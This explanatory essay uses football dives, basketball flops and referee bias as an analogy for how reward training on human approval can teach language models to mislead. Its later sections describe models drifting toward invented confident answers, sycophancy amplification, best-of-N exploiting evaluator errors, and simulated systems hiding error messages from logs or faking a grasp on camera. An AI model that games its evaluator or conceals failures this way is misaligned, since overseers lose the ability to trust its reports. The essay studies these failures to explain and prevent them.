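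Tiredness alone would not explain this gap, because both teams have played for the same length of time. Derbyshire and colleagues allow that teams defending a lead might be more tired, but think it unlikely. A losing team may also tackle harder as time runs out and cause more real injuries. The gap reflects both a fall in minor injuries among the teams that wanted play to continue and a rise among the others. Some players on the losing teams may have been hurt but got up quickly. If so, the gap includes hidden injuries as well as false ones, and we cannot use it to work out how many players were faking.

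The observers also knew what the study was looking for and which team stood to benefit, and only one person watched each match. But the result held across tournaments with different observers. Many of the suspicious injuries, like the football dives, began with contact, so players may have exaggerated injuries more often than they invented them.

Derbyshire and colleagues also interviewed seven Premier League players and three managers, without telling them the purpose beforehand. Four players admitted to playing up an injury or going down easily, and six said opponents feigned injury. One of the four said he did it only at the end of a game, and another said his team had been winning when he did it. All three managers denied telling players in advance to do this, but one called the tactic "clever" and another said he might tell a player who was already down to stay there and rest.

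These admissions are useful because outsiders usually have to guess at intention. But they fit the injury counts less neatly than they seem to, because the players were asked about going down or exaggerating an injury to win a free kick or penalty, and the question did not mention wasting time. The sample was also small, as only ten of the 22 people Derbyshire and colleagues approached agreed to talk. Football has since increased the disadvantage of a stoppage by generally keeping the injured player off the field for a minute.

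### Flopping that hurts the flopper's team

In basketball, the player who dives is often the defender. If an attacker runs into a defender who has already taken up a legal, stationary position, the referee should call an offensive foul, which gives the defender's team the ball. A defender can try to get this call by throwing himself backwards after light contact.

*Deception and decision making in professional basketball* (Morgulev, Azar and colleagues, 2014) examined 501 collisions from the 2009/10 season of Israel's top league that might have deserved an offensive foul. The defender fell in 250 of them. Experts who could replay the collisions in slow motion judged that almost two thirds of the falls were intentional. This share is not comparable with the 6 per cent in the football study, because the basketball sample contained only situations in which a fall might win a foul.

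*Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* (Morgulev, Azar and colleagues, 2018) reports that referees called an offensive foul on 48 of the 250 falls, or 19.2 per cent. Flops succeeded less often, at a rate below 10 per cent, according to *Are 'flops' a success in basketball?* (2014), a summary from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. Defenders who stayed standing got the call only 3 per cent of the time, although the experts thought 23.1 per cent of them deserved it.

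Flopping improved a defender's chances of getting the call by up to about seven percentage points. For a flop to be worthwhile, the call must therefore help his team about fourteen times as much as the fall hurts it. The harm is substantial, because play usually continues while the defender is on the floor, leaving four players to defend against five. Morgulev and colleagues concluded that flopping did the defending team more harm than good. The seven points are only a rough estimate of what a flop adds, since the defenders who fell may have taken harder knocks than those who did not.

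The researchers found no warning or technical foul for flopping in the whole season, so punishment does not explain this result. Even in later guidance from FIBA, basketball's world governing body, a first fake drew only a warning. With *q* at zero, flopping was not worthwhile because *C* was too high.

Elia Morgulev, the lead researcher, believes players keep flopping, even if it hurts the team, because players and teams have never worked out how much they lose by it. But he and his colleagues also think some of the reasons are rational. The benefits may be easier to see than the harm. A successful flop brings an immediate call that everyone credits to the defender. When a flop fails and the other team scores, it might have scored anyway, and the defender's whole team shares the blame. A defender may also notice how rarely referees help players who stay on their feet.

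The payoff condition therefore predicts behaviour only if *B*, *S* and *C* are the gains and losses that the player notices. The same applies in reinforcement learning, where a consequence that never enters the reward does not affect what the model learns. The trouble that a false answer causes a user months later does not lower the model's reward unless someone feeds that result back into training.

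### Why most falls are not dives

David and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the football falls they analysed were contact falls. We cannot infer from this how often players are honest, because a player knocked over by a tackle had no decision to make. To measure honesty, we would need to know how often players could have dived and chose not to. Most of those occasions involve no fall, so they do not appear in the figures.

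The percentage also leaves out some falls, because after the first nine matches the observer stopped recording players who slipped or tripped by themselves. And players who could have stayed up may have exaggerated some of the contact falls.

Lack of opportunity probably explains a good deal. A convincing dive needs an opponent close enough to have committed a foul, and a player has only a moment to recognise the chance. Diving also gains little in many parts of the pitch. A midfielder who falls without being touched gives up the ball for a one-in-three chance of a free kick that may lead to nothing.

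This does not explain what happens in the penalty area. A dive there has a one-in-three chance of winning a penalty and almost no risk of punishment, which makes it worth about 0.26 goals, roughly twice as much as an ordinary shot. Attackers in the area with a defender nearby should therefore dive constantly, and StatsBomb finds it a mystery that they do not try it more often.

Part of the answer may be that one-third is too high an estimate for additional dives. It is the success rate of the dives that players chose to attempt, presumably at promising moments. A dive in a situation where the player would normally have stayed up would probably look less convincing and succeed less often. Existing dives can therefore have a high average success rate even if players would gain nothing by diving more.

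A player may also avoid diving to protect his reputation. StatsBomb cites the forward Wilfried Zaha as an example of a player whom referees can come to distrust if he goes down too often. The payoff condition leaves this out because it covers each dive in isolation. Suppose a forward suffers five real fouls in the penalty area in a season, and one notorious dive makes referees ten percentage points less likely to give him each penalty. He would lose an average of 5 × 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.39 goals, which is more than the 0.26 he could expect to gain from the dive.

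There is little evidence that referees are more suspicious of players known for diving. StatsBomb offers no figures and thinks most players escape the label. In basketball, Morgulev and colleagues found that the reputations of players and teams made no significant difference to offensive-foul calls, but they measured how successful the players were, not whether they were known for flopping. A reputation can restrain a player only if the referee remembers him. A reward model of the kind used in RLHF typically scores each answer with no record of earlier answers from the model being trained, so fooling it once does not make it score later answers more strictly.

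Finally, some players may think that diving is wrong. One of the seven players Derbyshire and colleagues interviewed said that he had never dived and never would, and another said, "that's not me". Becker's model allows for this, because he lists a person's willingness to break the law among the influences on offending. But willingness can explain any result after the fact if it is inferred from whether a player dived. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure players' attitudes separately and then see whether those who disapprove of diving still refuse when a penalty would decide the match.

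I think opportunity and incentives better explain where dives happen, since the pattern across the pitch closely follows the stakes. Norms and reputation may better explain why there are so few in the penalty area, but none of these studies measured either. The interviews suggest that norms vary between teams. The player who said "that's not me" also recalled that when he trained with foreign teams, people asked him why he didn't fake injuries. Pressure may also weaken this kind of restraint. Derbyshire and colleagues cite research on youth football in which bad conduct increased where the pressure to win was strong.

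## How referees err, and which errors can be exploited

In the payoff condition for a dive, *p* is the chance that the referee wrongly awards a foul. A player can try to cause a referee's mistakes if they follow a pattern, but can do little if they are random. A referee's overall accuracy does not show whether his mistakes follow a pattern.

### Two referees with the same error rate

In this invented example, two referees each judge 200 challenges in which nobody commits a foul. The attacker falls in half of them and stays on his feet in the rest. Referee A wrongly gives a free kick 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the attacker falls. Referee B does so 2 per cent of the time when the attacker stays up and 18 per cent of the time when he falls.

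| | Wrong free kicks when the attacker stays up | Wrong free kicks when he falls | Overall error rate | Error rate if every attacker falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee A | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Referee B | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 10% | 18% |

Referee A's errors are random, because nothing the attacker sees or does predicts them, so falling gains him nothing. Referee B's errors are systematic, because falling raises an attacker's chance of an undeserved free kick by 16 percentage points. Strictly, *p* in the payoff condition should be this difference, since a player who stays up occasionally gets an undeserved free kick too.

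The last column matters to anyone who tests a referee before players have learned his habits. Referee B judges the same way throughout, but his error rate on these challenges nearly doubles once every attacker falls. A referee's measured accuracy therefore depends on how players behaved during the test.

In reinforcement learning, too, although random errors in the reward make learning slower and less steady, they tend to average out over many thousands of answers, so no kind of answer benefits for long. But if an evaluator approves wrong answers more often when they contain statistics, including statistics raises the average reward, so training makes them more common.

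A systematic error is useful only to someone who can act on it. An attacker can trigger some errors by choosing to fall. Players cannot trigger a bias towards the home team, but it may still change how they play, because they know where the match is. If referees favour home teams, a home defender can risk a harder tackle.

### How well referees tell fouls from dives

*The Effect of Blurred Perceptual Training on the Decision Making of Skilled Football Referees* (Van Biemen, Koedijker and colleagues, 2018) tested 22 referees from the top three Dutch leagues, four of whom also refereed internationally. Each watched 26 ambiguous incidents from the 2006 World Cup, half of them fouls, and had three seconds after each clip to decide whether it was a foul. They were right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

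The referees showed no overall preference for calling a foul or letting play go on. If both kinds of error were about equally common, they gave a free kick in almost a quarter of the clips that showed no foul. In real matches, David and colleagues found that a third of dives won a free kick. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the no-foul clips may have shown fair tackles rather than dives, and players choose promising moments to dive. Two experienced referees decided the correct answers in the test, so the scores partly measure how much referees agree with each other.

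The lack of an overall preference does not show that these referees are like Referee A, because Referee B would also look neutral if he missed enough real fouls on players who stayed up. To find out whether a player could exploit the errors, van Biemen and colleagues would have had to compare verdicts on similar contacts followed by different falls.

These clips came from an earlier experiment by Renden and others, which found that referees and skilled players judged such incidents better than fans and novices did. But in the study by Morris and Lewis, people who knew football well were no better at spotting exaggeration than people who did not. That study used amateurs told to exaggerate, and experience may help more with the subtler falls of professionals.

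Van Biemen and colleagues also tried to improve the referees' judgement. Half of them spent about twenty minutes judging blurred clips of fouls, and the other half judged the same clips unblurred. The blur hid details such as facial expressions but left the movement of the bodies visible. In a second test, accuracy rose from 75.9 to 79.7 per cent in the group that had trained on blurred clips and fell from 77.3 to 72.7 per cent in the other. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but neither group's own change was, and more than half of the gap came from the second group's unexplained decline. The idea still has some appeal, because players can easily fake a pained expression but have less control over how their bodies move when hit.

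Referees seem to do no better in matches. According to a BioMed Central blog post, earlier research found that elite referees judged between 64 and 77 per cent of incidents correctly during matches. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of seven matches in New Zealand in which five FIFA-qualified referees got 64 per cent of 144 incidents right. They got 51 per cent right in the first fifteen minutes of each half, and 70 per cent at other times.

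A sample of 144 incidents is too small to establish that this pattern is general, and referees' extra early mistakes may be missed fouls rather than rewarded dives. It is therefore unclear whether a player would do better to dive early. David and colleagues found no significant difference in how often players dived early and late in matches.

### Extra seconds for the home team

The referee adds time at the end of each half to make up for stoppages. This added time is a convenient place to look for bias, because the referee alone decides when the half ends and anyone with a recording can measure how much time was added.

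In 2005, Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast reported that referees let matches run longer when the home team was losing by one goal than when it was winning by one. The bias was larger when more people attended, but smaller when the stadium was closer to full. They took a fuller stadium to mean that more of the crowd supported the visitors, and concluded that referees were giving in to pressure from the home supporters.

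Békés, Borza and Fleck repeated the comparison in *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (2024), using 6,667 matches from the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2011 and 2021. Referees added about 13 seconds more when the home team was a goal behind, which is 5 per cent of the average added time. This estimate allows for the time the ball was out of play, cards, substitutions, and how far up the pitch the losing team was attacking, since referees often let an attack finish before ending a match.

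Many matches in 2020 and 2021 were played in empty stadiums because of the pandemic, which allowed a test of the crowd explanation. The bias was only one second smaller in those matches, but the margin of error on that change runs from a fall of about 11 seconds to a rise of about 9. Békés and colleagues concluded that the crowd was not the cause, though the range is too wide to establish that. Some bias probably remained without a crowd, but the crowd could still account for much of it in normal times.

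Another study of added time found a much larger gap in favour of home teams than Békés and colleagues did. As Walker and colleagues report, Kocsoy (2025) examined 3,550 matches in six leagues with a one-goal difference after 90 minutes. Referees ended the match 44 seconds sooner when the home team was ahead than when the visitors were, and the gap rose to 50 seconds with a crowd present. Békés and colleagues found a gap of only 12 seconds before applying any controls, so their controls do not explain the difference between the studies. Kocsoy's data include a Turkish league and more recent seasons, which may explain some of it.

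Békés and colleagues think that referees respond to the home club itself. Clubs that finished in the top six of their league gained 23 seconds, compared with 11 for the rest. The top club gained almost 30 seconds when it was losing at home to the bottom one, which gained nothing in the reverse fixture. The researchers suggest that referees are swayed by the host's hospitality and by famous players and managers who argue with them. They found no sign that referees who favoured big clubs went on to get more work in European competitions.

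If arguing produces the extra seconds, players are exploiting the bias. But the researchers had no record of who argued with the referee, so this remains a guess. The advantage is also small. They estimate that it earns an influential club almost 0.4 league points a season, which must be too high, because they multiply the benefit by all 38 matches. A club plays only 19 at home and is a goal behind at the end of only some of those.

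### Added time at the World Cup

Butler, Butler and Singleton (2025), in *Objective Calls Under the Spotlight*, looked for the effect of pressure by timing both halves of all 115 matches at the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 European Championship from television broadcasts. Most teams at these tournaments play on neutral ground, so home advantage matters less. The same referee also applies the same rules in both halves of a match, with more at stake in the second.

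Referees added an average of 181 seconds to first halves and 380 seconds to second halves. Much of the difference reflects the greater number of substitutions, goals and cards after half-time. Once the researchers allowed for the number of stoppages, 86 seconds remained unexplained. Their fullest model gave a difference of 121 seconds, but that estimate is for hypothetical halves with no stoppages. All the second halves in the data had at least three substitutions, so 86 seconds is a better guide.

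Even the 86-second gap may not be due to bias. Butler and colleagues counted stoppages but did not time them. If a substitution or an injury takes longer near the end of a match, perhaps because a player on the winning team leaves the pitch slowly, the referee should add more time for it. If pressure on referees caused the gap, it should also be larger in knockout matches, where a defeat eliminates a team. Instead, it was almost a minute larger in group matches, though this difference was not statistically significant.

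At the World Cup, Butler and colleagues found no reliable link between the score and the time referees added to second halves. The University of Stirling's news item on the paper, *Football referees add unexplained additional time when results are on a knife edge*, said that a one-goal increase in the margin at 90 minutes would reduce added time by about a minute. The paper does not support this claim. That minute is the difference between the margin's effect in second halves and its effect in first halves, and it arose mainly because referees added less time to close first halves.

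Long second halves affect the value of feigning an injury, although they do not favour either team by themselves. Each time a player received treatment and carried on, referees added about 17 seconds in first halves and about 28 in second halves, though the evidence for this difference is weak. A player who feigns an injury to waste time gains only if his treatment lasts longer than the time the referee adds for it.

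### What changed when the crowds left

Home teams win more often than visitors in most sports. In the Bundesliga, Germany's top football division, they won 45 per cent of matches between 2016 and 2024 and lost 30 per cent. *During and after COVID-19* (Schank, Voigt and Orthey, 2024) found that a home team's chance of winning fell by 13 percentage points when the league resumed in empty stadiums in May 2020. But home advantage returned the next season, although most matches still had no spectators.

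Argentina's home teams also did worse without their supporters. *Visitors Out!* (Fioravanti, Delbianco and Tohmé, 2023) compared 103 matches played without spectators with matches that only home supporters could attend. On average, home teams scored about 0.31 goals more than the visitors when their supporters were present and 0.17 fewer when they were absent.

These results do not show how much of home advantage comes from the referee, because supporters may also encourage players to run harder. In research that Schank and colleagues summarise, home teams in the empty German stadiums covered less ground, took fewer shots, committed more fouls and received more yellow cards. A referee who books more home players might have become fairer, or he might be seeing more bad tackles. Békés and colleagues raise the same objection to several studies in which the home team's advantage in cards shrank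 during the pandemic.

Teams had also just spent weeks without playing, and players may have avoided physical contact for fear of infection. The return of home advantage in Germany could mean that teams got used to silence, or that the early drop came more from the disruption of lockdown than from the missing crowd.

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because researchers can play crowd noise to referees while keeping the incidents the same. Butler and colleagues cite work by Nevill and others (2002) showing that noise can influence referees' decisions. This makes some crowd effect plausible, although a recording puts less pressure on a referee than a full stadium does.

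### The NBA grades its officials

Since 2015, the National Basketball Association (NBA) has published its assessment of officials' calls in the last two minutes of close games. In *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, Pelechrinis (2022) analysed eight seasons of these reports. When officials called a violation, they were right more than 95 per cent of the time, but they missed about 20 per cent of the violations that took place.

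The balance between missed and wrong calls varied widely by offence. Officials missed about 60 per cent of offensive fouls, the call a defender tries to win by flopping, and about 9 per cent of the offensive foul calls they made were wrong. They missed 76 per cent of travelling violations, in which a player takes too many steps with the ball.

A defender cannot learn from these figures how often a flop works. He would need to know what share of flops produce a call, whereas the 9 per cent is a share of the fouls that officials called. Nor can he work it out from the reports, because the league does not consistently list the moments when officials rightly ignored something. But if officials overlook most offensive fouls, a defender who has really been run into has good reason to fall dramatically.

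Pelechrinis also found that between 2015 and 2019, officials' errors favoured the home team about 142 more times than chance would predict, with the strongest imbalance in the play-offs. From 2020 to 2022, the imbalance almost disappeared. Fans were absent for part of that period, but the league had also started letting coaches challenge one call per game, so we cannot attribute the change to the absence of fans alone.

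Of the 106 players with enough calls to analyse, 12 also benefited from errors to a statistically significant degree, and most of these were stars. Luck alone would produce about five such players on average, and 12 or more only about seven times in a thousand. Officials may be giving stars the benefit of the doubt. But the calculation also credits a player with every foul he gets away with, so it can't distinguish players who exploit the officials' limited view by hiding fouls from players whom officials favour because they are famous.

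### When the judged person knows the bias

Studies of added time, home advantage and NBA calls show that referees, or at least results, lean one way, but few show players exploiting the bias. Morgulev and colleagues, who studied flops in basketball, found that many defenders fell on purpose and that this somewhat improved their chance of getting the call. Those defenders were creating the condition under which referees err, even though falling usually hurt their team.

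A player cannot cause a referee's racial bias, but he may anticipate it. Pelechrinis summarises research by Price and Wolfers, who found that NBA players in the seasons from 1992 to 2004 had more fouls called against them when the officials were of another race. A follow-up study found the same bias between 2003 and 2006 but not between 2007 and 2010. The first findings had become known by then, and officials may have corrected themselves in response. Pelechrinis found no racial bias in more recent technical fouls, which officials give mainly for misconduct.

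In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) studied how the people being judged respond. They looked at Major League Baseball pitches that batters let pass, which the umpire had to call as balls or strikes. Umpires called fewer strikes when the pitcher's race or ethnicity differed from their own, but mainly where they were under little scrutiny. According to SMU, the university of one of the researchers, some ballparks had a system called QuesTec that monitored the umpires' calls. In ballparks without it, white, Hispanic and black pitchers all got more strikes from umpires of their own group.

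When pitchers could expect such a bias, they threw more pitches that left the umpire little room for judgement, such as fastballs over the middle of home plate. Batters find these pitches easiest to hit, so a pitcher who avoids the edges of the strike zone may get worse results and look less able than he is. According to SMU, the bias had a minimal direct effect on calls but a significant indirect effect through the pitchers' behaviour.

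These pitchers used their knowledge of a bias to protect themselves, but a pitcher could also use it to gain an advantage, as a diver tries to do. If an umpire tends to favour a pitcher, aiming just outside the zone becomes more attractive, much as a lenient evaluator makes a doubtful answer more attractive to an AI system. Either response depends on the pitcher being able to predict the error before he throws.

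Researchers disagree about whether the racial bias exists. Parsons and colleagues used data from 2004 to 2008, and Baseball Prospectus describes two later papers that re-examined the question over longer periods, one going back to 1989. The answer can depend on the data, the statistical model and how researchers classify players by race. This disagreement weakens the best evidence that athletes adapt to a judge's existing bias, but not the evidence that they create false impressions themselves, as defenders do by flopping and catchers do by framing pitches.

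### What a video review corrects

The most widely quoted figures on video review come from a study that Jochim Spitz and four others published in 2021, with support from IFAB. It covered 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. Video assistants made 9,732 checks, half of which took 22 seconds or less. The checks led to 795 reviews. Referees went to the pitch-side screen for 534 and relied on the video assistant's description for the other 261.

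The referees' first decisions were correct 92.1 per cent of the time, and the decisions after VAR intervention were correct 98.3 per cent of the time, so the error rate fell by almost four fifths. FIFA's *VAR discussed at IFAB media briefing* (2018) gave a slightly higher final accuracy of 98.8 per cent, from an earlier count by the Belgian university KU Leuven that covered 972 competitive matches.

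The starting accuracy of 92 per cent is well above the 77 per cent that the Dutch referees managed on video clips, mostly because the clips were harder to judge. The VAR checks every goal, and many goals involve nothing controversial, whereas van Biemen and colleagues chose ambiguous challenges.

A more important gap in the figures, which Walker and colleagues point out, is that Spitz and colleagues left out "grey zone" incidents, on which their panels of five to ten referees could not agree. This was reasonable, because without agreement there is no accepted answer to compare with. But a skilful dive with slight contact is the kind of incident that divides a panel. The study shows that video corrects most clear mistakes, but it provides much less evidence about the doubtful falls that a player would choose to produce.

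The VAR protocol has the same limitation by design, since the VAR is supposed to step in only for clear and obvious errors. Video therefore reduces *p* most for falls that look plainly fake on replay, and may hardly change it for falls that remain debatable. This does not establish whether players have responded by diving less.

### A referee at the screen

Video review also adds new judgements, and each can go wrong. Walker and colleagues studied 1,520 Premier League matches over four seasons, from 2021 to 2025. VARs sent referees to the pitch-side screen 250 times. In five cases, the referee had not originally seen the incident. In the other 245, referees changed their decision 233 times and kept it 12 times.

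A reversal rate of 95 per cent could mean that VARs call referees over only for real mistakes, or that referees find it hard to disagree with a colleague who has seen the replay and thinks they are wrong. Walker and colleagues did not assess whether the final decisions were right, so their data fit both explanations. If referees often defer to the VAR, their second look adds little protection against the VAR's mistakes.

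Research by Garretsen and others, summarised by Walker and colleagues, suggests that the VAR's status matters too. In the top Dutch league between 2019 and 2021, younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions, and referees were more likely to dismiss their advice. This may be because junior VARs made weaker recommendations. But if referees give less weight to a junior colleague whatever the replay shows, the result of a review depends partly on who the VAR is.

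The English data cannot show whether video reduces home bias, though it might be expected to, since replays give the referee a second look and more time. Nine of the 12 decisions that referees kept after review concerned the home team. Walker and colleagues think this might reflect how close the screen is to home supporters, and they suggest moving it into the tunnel. However, 60 per cent of all reviews concerned the home team, so about seven of the 12 would be expected to do so anyway, and two extra cases are too few to justify moving the screen. The researchers' statistical test found no effect of home advantage or attendance, but with only 12 unchanged decisions it could easily have missed one.

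Officials must also decide how much of the footage counts. Western News (2026) reported that two disputed decisions at the 2026 World Cup had revived an argument about how far back a referee should look when deciding what belongs to the same passage of play. A foul in midfield may matter if a goal follows from it, but a replay, however clear, cannot show where one passage of play ends and the next begins.

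### Slow motion and harsher punishment

Slow motion can help referees answer some questions of fact, such as which player touched the ball last or whether a boot hit a shin. The BioMed Central post describes an early experiment in which referees who watched slow-motion replays made more accurate technical decisions, meaning whether there was a foul and who should get the free kick. The improvement was greatest at corner kicks, where many players push and hold each other at once and a referee watching at full speed cannot follow them all.

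In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues then tested foul play, where the decision is often more ambiguous. They compared referees' decisions on 60 clips of real tackles at normal speed and in slow motion. Slow motion made the referees harsher but no more accurate.

One possible reason is that a slowed-down tackle seems to give the offender more time to pull out, so it looks more deliberate. Slow motion also removes information about speed, which a referee needs to judge force. In football this directly affects the punishment, because the choice of card depends on how severe the challenge was.

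The errors that slow motion adds are systematic, since officials tend to err towards severity and everyone can recognise when slow motion is used. A player cannot choose the replay speed, but he can expect officials to review a serious tackle. If he has really been fouled, exaggerating the pain may help get his opponent sent off. It could also backfire, because the replay may show him clutching a part of his leg that nobody touched. The experiment did not vary how the fouled player behaved, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

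A slow-motion replay can therefore expose a player who fell without contact, but it can also make an ordinary foul look worse than it was. Showing the tackle at full speed first might keep more of the replay's benefit, since referees could judge the force at full speed and then use slow motion to find the point of contact.

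## How training on human approval can teach a model to mislead

Unlike a footballer who exploits a referee's errors, a language model can come to exploit an evaluator's errors without noticing them or copying someone who has. Training makes the replies the evaluator approved more likely, including any it approved by mistake.

### Two replies to a question the model cannot answer

Suppose a user asks a question the model cannot answer. The model either invents a confident answer or admits it does not know. The evaluator cannot check the answer, so judges the reply by how helpful it looks, approving 60 per cent of the invented answers and 40 per cent of the admissions. The model receives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

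Let *π* be the probability that the model invents an answer. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, but this one has only *θ* = ln(*π* / (1 − *π*)), the log-odds of inventing an answer. When *θ* is zero, the two replies are equally likely, and raising *θ* makes inventing more likely.

A policy-gradient algorithm, a common kind of reinforcement learning for language models, repeats four steps:

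1. The model samples a reply, which is an invention with probability *π*.
2. The evaluator gives the reply a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm calculates how fast the logarithm of that reply's probability would change if *θ* rose. This slope is 1 − *π* for an invention and −*π* for an admission.
4. The algorithm changes *θ* by the step size × the reward × the slope.

A rejected reply therefore leaves *θ* where it was, an approved invention raises it, and an approved admission lowers it. With a step size of 1, the average change is

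*π* × 0.6 × (1 − *π*) − (1 − *π*) × 0.4 × *π* = *π*(1 − *π*)(0.6 − 0.4)

This is positive whenever *π* lies between 0 and 1, so training gradually makes the model more likely to invent answers. The calculation has no term for whether a reply is true or what the evaluator believes, and the model doesn't have to intend to mislead.

If the model starts by inventing 5 per cent of the time, an approved invention adds 0.95 to *θ* but occurs in only 3 per cent of steps. An approved admission subtracts just 0.05 but occurs in 38 per cent of them. The average change is 0.0285 − 0.019 = 0.0095. Treating these average changes as a smooth curve gives the following course:

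| Steps of size 1 | Probability of inventing an answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 58 | 10% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 124 | 50% |
| 149 | 75% |
| 191 | 90% |

The drift is slow at first because the model rarely produces an invention for the evaluator to approve. A single run would be much more erratic than the table, since one approved invention at the start would raise the probability from 5 to about 12 per cent. Developers avoid such jumps by taking smaller steps and averaging over many replies.

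The drift depends only on the difference between the two approval rates. An evaluator who approved 90 per cent of inventions and 70 per cent of admissions would cause the same drift, and one who approved half of each would cause none on average. Strictness alone therefore doesn't prevent drift. Referee B, in the earlier example, refused 82 per cent of undeserved claims from attackers who fell but 98 per cent from those who stayed up, so falling still made an undeserved claim more likely to succeed.

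The difference depends on both false positives, where the evaluator approves an invention, and false negatives, where the evaluator rejects an honest admission of doubt. Both push the model towards inventing answers. If the evaluator began approving 60 per cent of the admissions, the drift would stop, even though the evaluator still couldn't recognise an invention.

### Replies the model never tries

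Training cannot make a reply more common if the model never produces it, because that reply never receives a reward. In the formula, *π*(1 − *π*) is zero when *π* is zero. Very rare replies spread very slowly. The model in the example would need about 541 steps to raise a reply's probability from 1 per cent to one half, and more than 5,000 steps if it started from 0.1 per cent.

The same factor appears in a more general result. In RLHF, the usual penalty for straying from the original behaviour stops the drift before it reaches 100 per cent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated where training would ideally end up under such a penalty. If the original model shows some behaviour with probability *p*, weak training changes that probability by roughly

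*β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

where *β* measures how hard training pushes for reward. In the two-reply example, a *β* of 1 raises inventions from 5 to 6 per cent, a *β* of 10 raises them to 28 per cent, and it takes a *β* of almost 15 to reach one half.

Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests when sycophancy should grow. If a model almost always corrects a particular false belief, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and a biased reward has little effect. If the model sometimes corrects the belief and sometimes agrees with it, a small preference for agreement has more effect. Under strong optimisation pressure, average rewards no longer reliably predict whether sycophancy will grow, because a few agreeable replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh a reward model's general preference for corrections. In their computational experiments,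 reward gaps were common and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

### Keeping the best of many answers

Random error averages out over many updates, but it matters more in best-of-*N*, where developers have a model write several answers and keep only the one with the highest score.

Referee A wrongly gave a free kick for one fair challenge in ten, whatever the attacker did. An attacker gets only one decision on each challenge, but if he could replay a fair challenge 20 times and keep the most favourable decision, he would get an undeserved free kick 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A model that writes 20 wrong answers has the same chance of getting at least one past an evaluator who approves a tenth of wrong answers at random. Only systematic errors can be exploited in a single attempt, but a system with many attempts can exploit random errors too.

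Best-of-*N* also favours answers whose scores vary widely. Suppose every admission of doubt scores 5, while an invention scores 3 or 7 with equal probability. Both average 5, so the policy-gradient algorithm would not, on average, shift the model towards either. But if a model invents 5 per cent of the time and writes 10 answers, the top-scoring one is an invention 22 per cent of the time. With 100 answers, this rises to 92 per cent.

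Shapira and colleagues proved the general rule for how much best-of-*N* changes the frequency of a behaviour. The change equals *N* times the covariance between the behaviour and *U* raised to the power *N* − 1, where *U* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. When *N* is large, this power is close to zero for all but the very highest-scoring answers, so the evaluator's errors on those answers matter most.

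### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Some evaluators misjudge work because they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards in that case. The evaluator in the paper sees some record of what a system did, such as a log, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever attempt seems more valuable given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it favours the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator.

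The evaluator may overestimate some attempts and underestimate others. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the best-looking policy with one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the work more, and it looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the work less, but it is really worse, because the system has given up something of value to make a good impression.

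Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the supervisor learns more about it but has no time left to advise her.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these failures must occur if the best-looking policy is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The best-looking policy then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so the difference between its apparent and true values must be larger. By the equation, that requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same record.

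One of their examples is an AI system that installs software on a user's computer. It installs a driver and then may try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on Nvidia's chips. The evaluator sees only the log. A failed installation normally produces an error message there, but the system can use a command that hides such messages. An empty log may therefore mean that the system never tried to install CUDA or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

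An example with invented values shows how a model can be rewarded for hiding an error. Suppose that leaving CUDA alone is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. An evaluator who sees an empty log, and thinks it equally likely that CUDA was left alone or that a failure was hidden, will value it at −3. This is better than the −5 for a visible error, so the evaluator rewards the worse outcome. The evaluator would prefer to see the error only if they were more than five-sixths sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

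Lang and colleagues simulated a system whose empty log could mean either that it had not tried to install CUDA or that it had failed and hidden the errors. When the evaluator thought these explanations equally likely, the system learned to hide errors. A more suspicious evaluator, who was 90 per cent sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure, led the system to a different mistake in another simulation. It attempted the installation with its errors visible when it would have done better not to try, because the evaluator would probably have taken an honest decision not to try for a cover-up.

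Football has versions of both failures. A successful dive makes the referee overestimate what the defender did. Giving up a promising attack so that the referee will not underestimate a real push is closer to overjustification.

Developers who know exactly how an evaluator interprets the record can correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. The system found the truly best policy in three but still hid errors in the fourth. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so developers cannot tell from the evaluator's preferences how much the evaluator objects to the suppression.

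The theory describes the policy that would score highest after unlimited feedback. Training may never find that policy, especially if the system rarely tries the misleading action. The theory also assumes that the evaluator does not know how the system usually behaves. An evaluator who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average. Similarly, a referee who knew how often a player dived could discount his falls by the right amount.

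Deceptive inflation is close to the biological definition of deception, with reward as the benefit. It does not meet the traditional philosophical definition, because Lang and colleagues do not require the system to have intentions or beliefs of its own.

### The robot hand and its camera

Deceptive inflation had already happened by accident with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described how the hand was trained, using an early form of RLHF that OpenAI had developed with DeepMind. People compared pairs of short video clips, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach a different simulated robot to do a backflip. To fix the false grasp, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

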